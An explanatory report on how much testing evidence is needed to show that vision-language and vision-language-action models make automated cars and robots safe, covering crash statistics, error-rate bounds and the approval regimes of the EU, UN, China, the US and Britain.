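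Suppose a driving model misreads 2% of scenes and its grader makes the same mistake on 60% of those. The grader catches only the other 40%, so it reports a misread rate of 0.8%. If it finds no errors in 3,000 scenes, the upper limit on the true rate is therefore 0.25% instead of 0.1%. NVIDIA has people review the events that its software flags, which removes false alarms but doesn't find the errors it missed. To measure those, people also have to label a random sample of the scenes that the grader passed.

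### What Waymo's crash record shows

Waymo has the largest published record for a car with a VLM in its design. According to Waymo, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. They were in about three crashes with a serious injury or a death, whereas average human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have been in about 58. For crashes with any injury, the figures are about 183 and 1,024.

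Gaps this large are hard to explain by chance or by flaws in the comparison. The human figure for serious injuries includes no correction for unreported crashes, which makes Waymo look slightly worse than it should. The human average includes drunk and distracted drivers, so beating it is easier than beating a careful driver. The comparison excludes motorways, and the cities involved get little snow.

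Waymo's mileage is close to Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but it doesn't meet their conditions, which are a single unchanged system and no deaths. Waymo combines all its software versions, and doesn't report deaths separately because it has too few miles for a significant result. Tsui (2026), in *ML at Waymo*, put the total at more than 170 million miles at the end of 2025, so roughly a third of the miles come from the following six months. Waymo says that splitting the data by version would leave too little in each part, which is true, but combining versions also means that a worse VLM introduced last month would barely change the figures.

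The record sets an upper limit on the harm a VLM could be causing. At an average of 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles take about 10.9 million hours. Three serious crashes in that time put the true rate below about 7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, with 95% confidence. If the VLM was on board throughout, which Waymo doesn't specify, the rate of serious crashes it causes must also be below that limit. In the worked example, the version with a useless detector would have caused about 11 serious crashes, so the record would rule it out. The version with a working detector would have caused about two, and crash counts can't distinguish it from a VLM that never causes harm or one that prevents dozens of crashes.

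Unnecessary braking should appear mainly as rear-end crashes. Waymo's advantage is smallest in this category, with 88 injury crashes against 169 expected for human drivers, compared with 15 against 404 for collisions between vehicles at intersections. The published counts don't show which car was in front, whether it braked unnecessarily, or whether the VLM contributed to the crash.

### The same car with and without the model

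To isolate the VLM's effect, testers would run each scene with and without the VLM, changing nothing else. Suppose they do this for the 3,000 critical scenes, before any detector or checker steps in, and get these invented results.

| | Handled well without the VLM | Handled badly without the VLM |
|---|---|---|
| Handled well with the VLM | 2,390 | 550 |
| Handled badly with the VLM | 10 | 50 |

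The car handles 600 scenes (20%) badly without the VLM and 60 (2%) with it. The VLM removes 550 hazards and adds 10. An accuracy test would count only the 60 errors and leave out most of the VLM's value.

The 10 new hazards still deserve individual attention. Topan and colleagues cite safety researcher Philip Koopman's example of a car that is safer than human drivers overall but mostly crashes into pedestrians in high-visibility vests. If all 10 hazards involved road workers, the VLM would make the car safer for most people by putting road workers at greater risk.

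The comparison also has to cover ordinary driving, where a VLM can cause harm by reporting dangers that don't exist. Suppose it causes one unnecessary hard stop in 100 hours, and one such stop in 100,000 leads to severe harm. That adds 10⁻⁷ per hour. Without a VLM to monitor, the detector plays no part, and the checker passes half of the bad paths as before. The totals are then

- without the VLM: 10⁻² × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁵ per hour
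- with the VLM: 2 × 10⁻⁷ + 10⁻⁷ = 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour

The VLM makes the car about 33 times safer in these scenes, but the car still doesn't meet the target of 10⁻⁷. A developer can therefore have very good reason to include a VLM without having enough evidence to release the car.

The version without the VLM must be a fair alternative. If the VLM only sends separate messages to the driving system, engineers can easily disconnect it. In Waymo's design, however, the VLM passes embeddings to a decoder, and the components can be trained together. Blanking those embeddings would give the decoder inputs unlike any in its training, which alone might make the car drive badly. Engineers would have to retrain the system without the VLM, or the comparison would overstate the VLM's benefit.

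Running the weaker version on public roads would be hard to justify at 10⁻⁵ per hour, so most of the comparison should be done in simulation and on test tracks. Unnecessary warnings are easier to count, because engineers can run the VLM in a car that doesn't act on its output and record each time it would have braked. Waymo's crash data include no such comparison.

### Three views of what is enough

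Crash statistics for the whole car are the most direct evidence, since they count actual injuries and need no assumptions about detectors or correlations, but they arrive too late to justify a first release. If a car's true rate of severe harm were 10⁻⁶ per hour, it would severely harm about 30 people in the 3 × 10⁷ hours of driving needed to test it against the target. Waymo says it uses its safety case and its approval rules for each new version to decide whether the car is safe enough, then uses crash data to check that judgement afterwards.

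Claims about single functions are easier to prove in advance. NVIDIA's sample targets include at most one unnecessary high-speed emergency stop in 10,000 hours, and at most one camera error relevant to lane changes in the same period. About 30,000 hours without such an event would establish either. But a limit of one error in 10,000 hours satisfies a target of one death in 10 million hours only if no more than one error in 1,000 is fatal. The developer needs separate evidence that so few errors are fatal, and then has to add up the risks from every function, including those that nobody listed.

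The third approach is to release a few cars, monitor them and expand gradually. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* argues that cars in wide use would cover more miles, learn faster and become safer sooner. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones. Waymo also argues that driving without a person on board exposes situations that simulation and supervised driving can hide. The argument for early release assumes that the cars are already at least as safe as human drivers and that updates improve them. But an update to a VLM can also break behaviour that used to work, and pedestrians haven't agreed to take part in the trial.

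A staged release is the most convincing of the three if the component tests come first. A hundred cars driving a total of 300,000 hours would meet about 3,000 critical scenes. If the rate of severe harm is 2 × 10⁻⁷ people per hour, the expected number of people severely harmed is 0.06, and at 10⁻⁶ it is 0.3. The release would carry about a hundredth of the full trial's risk and show the developer how often the VLM misreads real scenes. Recordings from the drives can also show whether the simulator and the assumed mix of scenes were right. Zhao and colleagues recommend rechecking the simulator as such data arrive.

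### A list for each kind of system

The amounts below follow from the rule of three and would change with the target. A developer who saw even one failure would need more evidence.

For a VLM that advises a driving system:

- Counts of each kind of critical scene per 100 hours, from recordings made where the car will operate.
- 3,000 representative critical scenes without a misreading, to support a limit of 0.1%. People should label them, and the VLM's developers should never have had access to them.
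- 30,000 hours of ordinary driving, replayed from recordings, in which the VLM's advice never causes an unnecessary emergency stop. This supports a limit of one in 10,000 hours.
- Response times on the car's own computer in the same scenes, including the slowest.
- A comparison of the car with and without the VLM, listing each hazard that it adds.

For a VLA that proposes the car's path:

- Closed-loop results for each manoeuvre, weighted by how often it occurs. For one serious conflict at intersections in 20,000 hours, this means every intersection from 60,000 hours of representative driving, with no such conflict.
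- A comparison of simulated and real drives for each claim that depends on simulation, with separate results for scenes in which the car leaves its recorded path.
- 300 of the VLA's own dangerous paths, all blocked by the checker, to support a claim that it misses no more than 1%. If the VLA proposes a dangerous path in 2% of critical scenes, finding 300 takes about 15,000 scenes.
- Tests of the fallback at the moments when the VLA fails, including those in which a second planner makes the same mistake.
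- A limited first release, with a stated number of hours and a failure count at which it stops.

For a robot planner:

- A target per task, because a household robot has no equivalent of the human death rate per hour. The target should separate a dropped cup from a burn.
- 3,000 real tasks without a serious failure, to support a limit of one in 1,000. At five minutes each, including resetting the room, this takes 250 hours, far more than the usual trials of 20 runs but within reach of a company with several robots.
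- 300 real trials with a hazard in view, such as a steel cup beside the microwave, in which the robot never carries out the dangerous action. This supports a limit of 1% for those hazards only.
- Matched real and simulated runs, with the correlation reported before any simulated result counts towards the target.
- A comparison with a simpler planner, such as a fixed list of steps, that counts the accidents each one causes and the requests for help each one makes.

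## What regulators require before approval

A developer may never have to show a regulator most of this evidence. In the EU and China, an authority has to approve a new type of automated car before the manufacturer can sell it. In the United States, the manufacturer certifies the car itself, and the regulator mostly acts after something has gone wrong.

The rules also depend on whether a person supervises the car, as at Level 2, or not, as at Level 4. At Level 3, the car drives itself in certain conditions, but the person must take over when asked. The UN's new rules on automated driving don't cover assisted systems, according to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024) covers those systems. Different rules could therefore apply to the same VLM in a car with a driver and in a robotaxi.

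### The EU: numbers for braking but not for gestures

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers fully automated vehicles that work in a predefined area, drive a fixed route or park themselves. The manufacturer applies to a national approval authority. The authority, or a testing company acting for it, audits how the manufacturer manages safety, assesses its safety argument, and carries out spot checks and tests.

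The manufacturer has to show that the vehicle is free of "unreasonable risk", defined as a higher overall risk than a manually driven vehicle would pose in a comparable service. A footnote gives one death in 10 million hours as a possible criterion, but manufacturers may use another if they can justify it.

The vehicle must respond appropriately to roadworks, accidents, emergency vehicles and law enforcement officers. A car that drives past an officer's raised palm therefore breaks the rules. But the performance requirements don't specify how many such signals a car may misread, or how many an inspector should test.

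They are far more exact about other vehicles cutting in. The car has to avoid a collision if the time to collision at the moment of the cut-in is longer than

t = v ÷ (2β) + ρ + τ ÷ 2

where v is the difference in speed, β is the car's braking (6 m/s²), ρ is the delay before it brakes (0.1 seconds) and τ is the time the brakes take to reach full force (0.3 seconds). If the car is 60 km/h faster than the vehicle cutting in, t is 1.64 seconds. An inspector can stage that on a track and see whether the cars touch. The rule applies only if the other vehicle was visible for at least 0.72 seconds beforehand. Similarly, at speeds up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid a pedestrian who crosses in plain view at up to 5 km/h.

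A geometric checker can prevent both kinds of collision, so the Regulation's most precise requirements cover errors that a conventional safeguard handles well. Its requirements are least precise for the scenes where a developer might add a VLM.

The Regulation recognises errors that occur without a fault. The hazards that the manufacturer must address include "false/missed detection", which covers both kinds of hallucination. The car must also detect its own "malfunctioning behaviour", a term that includes unintended behaviour as well as failures. A misread gesture arguably qualifies, so an authority could reasonably ask how the car would notice one. The Regulation sets no minimum detection rate or maximum false-alarm rate.

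Eriksson (2026) argues in *A Laboratory on the Road* that this approach evaluates how the whole system behaves rather than how its components work. That is broadly right, although inspectors see more than behaviour. Manufacturers have to outline the software architecture, describe their test methods and report the uncertainty of their results, and the authority checks that the real design matches the documents. An inspector should be able to learn from these documents that the car has a VLM, but not necessarily how often the VLM is wrong.

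Eriksson also argues that road testing and monitoring after sale erase the boundary between testing and deployment, making the public subjects in a continuing experiment. EU rules limit most fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type a year, according to the Norwegian legal site Europalov. The Commission removed the limit for automated valet parking in March 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *New EU rules pave the way for large-scale deployment* (2026). If 1,500 cars each drove ten hours a day, it would take more than five years without a death to confirm a rate below one death per 10 million hours. No authority can wait that long before approving them, so part of the testing has to take place after release, which supports Eriksson's argument.

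### The UN: a safety case in place of fixed tests

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely related sets of rules. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 is also open to countries that rely on self-certification.

The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft of Regulation No. 185 in an official notice on 30 July, and countries have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the Regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. That is later than the timing in UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), which reported that the new framework would enter into force in about a month. The notice still gives the number 185 in brackets, but working papers already use it.

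The draft global regulation on autonomous vehicles requires the manufacturer to make a safety case. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, calls this the draft's "center of gravity". The evidence has to come from simulation, test tracks and real roads, and the manufacturer must show that its simulation tools are credible. Authorities can ask for audits, demonstrations or more tests. According to UN News, the car also has to drive at least as well as a competent human, and the manufacturer must keep monitoring and reporting the car's performance after release.

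The Japanese co-chair of the drafting group told the forum that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict tests with pass marks, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Like UL 4600, this approach allows the safety case to cover hazards specific to VLMs, but a weak case will be accepted unless the assessor knows what is missing.

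In working papers from autumn 2026 that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, Britain lists requirements for which the Regulation gives no specific method of assessment. Japan points out that a single AI model that does the whole driving task is hard to inspect, that its behaviour may be hard to reproduce, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of a crash. Japan proposes identifying the issues before deciding whether such systems need their own requirements.

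### China: a safety file and outside tests

China's GB 44721-2026 is a mandatory national standard for cars and trucks with Level 3 or Level 4 systems. It takes effect on 1 July 2027, according to the industry ministry, cited in Xinhua's *China unveils safety standard for autonomous driving systems* (2026). According to GlobalAutoRegs, the standard was published on 30 July 2026 and will apply first to new vehicle types, then to all types from July 2028.

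The car must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. Internet Info Agency's *China Issues First Mandatory National Standard for L3/L4 Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) describes three stages of assessment. Assessors first examine the manufacturer's ability to manage safety, then review its safety documents. In the third stage, independent testing organisations run confirmatory tests on tracks and roads and in simulation. IGARR's *China: Updated GB standard* (2026), a March notice that predates the final text, calls the second stage "assessment of safety case".

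This standard is stricter than one based on the average driver, but harder to measure because crash statistics don't separate attentive drivers from the rest.

China may go further than the UN in examining the model itself. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026) reports that a national committee published six drafts on AI in vehicles in November, including one on testing end-to-end systems and one on assessing AI risks. The guide describes the drafts as guidance, so even the final versions wouldn't be mandatory. It was compiled with the help of language models and includes a warning that it isn't authoritative.

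The guide also describes a draft traffic law that would require automated cars to pass a test on following road rules. If the test includes officers' signals, it could measure one of the abilities that developers add VLMs to provide. A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect on 1 January 2027 (AutoTechInsight's *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems* (2026)).

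### The United States and Britain

No US federal authority judges how well a car drives before it goes on sale. The manufacturer certifies that the car meets federal safety standards, such as those for brakes, lights and crash protection. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can investigate defects and order recalls afterwards. Some states add their own controls, such as California, which requires permits for driverless cars.

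NHTSA also requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. These reports can reveal a pattern, but companies may ask the agency to withhold details. Tesla's reports on its two stopped cars lack the details an outsider would need to begin investigating a model's role.

The federal proposals are mostly voluntary or concern hardware. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA asked for comments on updating its guidance for automated driving, with possible chapters on safety cases, roadworks and encounters with emergency crews, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Comments are open until July 2027, and the guidance would remain voluntary. In 2025, the US government announced plans to revise standards that assume a human driver, such as those on gear controls and windscreen wipers. Those changes would make it easier to sell cars without manual controls but wouldn't add tests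 of how the cars drive. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 could bring safety cases into US law if the United States adopted it through its own rulemaking.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires authorisation before use. The government decides whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally, and an authorised company takes responsibility for how it drives. The Act requires safety principles that aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers. It also reserves the description "self-driving" for authorised vehicles, according to IGARR's *Regulatorische Neuigkeiten aus der Automobilbranche*. In June 2025, the government said it would implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027, with pilots of driverless taxi services from spring 2026. The detailed rules will largely determine how closely officials examine the models.

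### Tesla's application and the confidential evidence

Tesla's system, formerly called Full Self-Driving (Supervised) and now called Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, is driver assistance, so the driver must supervise it and remains responsible. Tesla describes it as a learned system, but that doesn't establish whether it contains a VLM. The dispute over its approval is still relevant because a VLA that proposes a car's path could also be hard to fit within existing rules.

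Article 39 of the EU's vehicle approval law lets a national authority approve new technology that conflicts with existing rules, provided that tests show it is at least as safe. The approval is provisional and national until the Commission, with the support of enough member states, extends it to the whole EU. Tesla argues in *Article 39* that its system chooses a path by continuous probabilistic optimisation, which doesn't fit rules written for deterministic software, and that parts of Regulation No. 171 would prevent the car from making safe manoeuvres it has learned.

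RDW, the Dutch authority, approved Tesla's FSD Supervised in April 2026. According to The Next Web (2026), Tesla supplied data from 1.6 million kilometres on EU roads and completed 4,500 track tests. RDW says in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* that it also carried out more than 1,000 test runs and compared cars using the system with recent Teslas without it.

That is a substantial programme, but 1.6 million kilometres (about a million miles) is less than half a percent of the distance Kalra and Paddock calculated for a claim about deaths. Even a record with no serious crashes would only put the rate below about one in 530,000 kilometres. The data are more informative about frequent events, such as hard braking or a driver taking over. To judge the comparison, an outsider would need to know which events RDW counted, how many occurred with and without the system, and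 whether the two groups drove on similar roads.

Much of this evidence is confidential. RDW normally declines to comment on applications because the information can affect share prices and competitors. The European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, objects in *Tesla approval pushes Europe towards a road safety cliff edge* (2026) that a committee meeting in private could allow hands-off driving across Europe based on one country's approval.

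Critics gained another reason to want the data when Reuters' *Tesla presented misleading ‘Full Self-Driving’ safety data to European regulators* found problems with the safety statistics Tesla had shown to officials. RDW declined to discuss those problems but said it doesn't rely on marketing claims or outside statistics, and that it had tested and audited the data from its own assessment. It didn't say whether it had assessed Tesla's US figures.

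Neither misleading US statistics nor RDW's assurances show whether the Dutch comparison was right. RDW presented its file to the other member states, so their regulators can question it, but independent researchers have much less information. An authority could let outsiders check the statistics by publishing the distances, event counts, definitions and margins of error, without revealing Tesla's code or other trade secrets.

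As of 5 December 2026, the EU had not approved Tesla's FSD Supervised. Approval requires votes from 15 of the 27 member states (55%), representing 65% of the population (EV Magazine, *Tesla FSD Supervised in Europe*, 2026). Italy's endorsement in November brought the number of supporting countries to 12 (Prior, *Foreign Policy Journal*, 2026), and France was reported on 4 December to be planning to vote in favour (Claims Journal, *France to Support Authorization of Tesla's Assisted Driving Technology at EU Level*, 2026). After a postponement, the committee will next meet on 15 December and may vote then (Reuters, *EU postpones discussion to approve Tesla's self-driving tech*, 2026). But the Commission still wants safety-related changes before any EU-wide approval (Jakobi, *Tesla Assisted Driving*, 2026).

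### Robots: the Machinery Regulation and the AI Act

The EU's Machinery Regulation, which applies from 20 January 2027, covers industrial robots and many others. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must be involved when a machine-learning system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" performs a safety function.

Whether a model needs independent assessment depends largely on what counts as a safety function. A model that detects people and stops the arm clearly performs one, but a VLA that chooses which cup to pick up may not if ordinary limits on speed and force protect the people nearby. The VLA in the robot that microwaves a steel cup might therefore not need independent assessment, although the manufacturer would still have to consider the fire hazard in its own risk assessment.

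The meaning of "self-evolving" is also unclear. A narrow reading would cover only systems that keep learning after sale, which would exclude those of most robot makers, who train a VLA and then freeze its weights. A broader reading would include any behaviour learned from data.

A machine covered by the rules on self-evolving systems must not act outside its defined task and movement space, and must record data about its safety-related decisions. The task is easy to define for a robot that moves boxes between two conveyors, but the manufacturer of a household robot that accepts any spoken request would first have to decide which requests to allow.

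The AI Act of 2024 builds on this classification. Its original text treats an AI system as high-risk if it is a safety component of a machine that needs independent assessment. The developer must then test the system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, and state its accuracy in the instructions. These duties were due to apply to machinery from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them by up to a year as part of wider amendments. Robot makers therefore need to check the amended text for both the date and the link to machinery law. For cars, the Act mostly leaves the requirements to vehicle law.

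### Error rates, detectors and model updates

None of these regimes sets a maximum hallucination rate for a VLM or a minimum performance for a failure detector. The AI Act's accuracy metrics come closest, but developers have considerable freedom in choosing them. This freedom matters because an error rate depends heavily on what the test counts, as GPT-4o's results on two driving tests showed.

Regulators have good reasons to avoid a universal limit on misread rates. A 2% rate might be acceptable for a VLM that can only slow the car, but far too high for a VLA that steers it. A fixed limit could also favour a car with an accurate model and a useless checker over one with an inaccurate model and an effective checker. But if regulators rely on the behaviour of the whole car instead, rare model errors may not show up in the results.

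In October, the Commission presented the UN group with simple indicators that it had tested on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, according to GlobalAutoRegs. Distance to the vehicle ahead separated crashes from normal driving with an ROC-AUC of 88%, and time to collision with 83%. But neither measure would show that a car had ignored an officer's signal and crossed an empty junction.

The regulatory gap is bigger for software updates. EU rules for automated cars rely on UN Regulation No. 156, under which the manufacturer assesses whether an update affects anything the authority approved, and returns to the authority if it does. China has a similar mandatory standard. In the United States, a manufacturer can generally change the software without permission if the car still meets federal standards. Under the Machinery Regulation, a change that the manufacturer didn't plan for can require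 a new assessment if it creates a hazard or increases a risk.

These procedures suit software in which engineers can trace the effects of a change. With a VLM, the manufacturer can't tell from the purpose of an update which approved functions it affects. The safest approach is to rerun all the critical scenes after every change and report any new failures to the authority. No regime described here explicitly requires this.

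The Netherlands has proposed that manufacturers run an audited management system for AI, covering data, training, testing and changes. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, authorities would then not have to repeat approval for each model update. Manufacturers could therefore fix dangerous errors sooner. But an audit of the process can't show that a particular update is safe, so the proposal would be stronger if it required manufacturers to rerun the tests on each update and give authorities access to the results.

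Authorities can already ask for more than the rules specify. An EU authority may test any performance requirement itself, so it could stage 100 encounters with officers, or ask for the VLM's error rate in the safety case. It would need staff who know what to test and what to ask for. An earlier UN proposal, GlobalAutoRegs' *AI*, warned that approval authorities and their testing companies had no frame of reference for auditing how manufacturers develop AI. A UN working group is writing a reference document on the subject and plans to submit it in June 2027 (GlobalAutoRegs). Draft changes to the automated driving rules may not arrive until January 2028.
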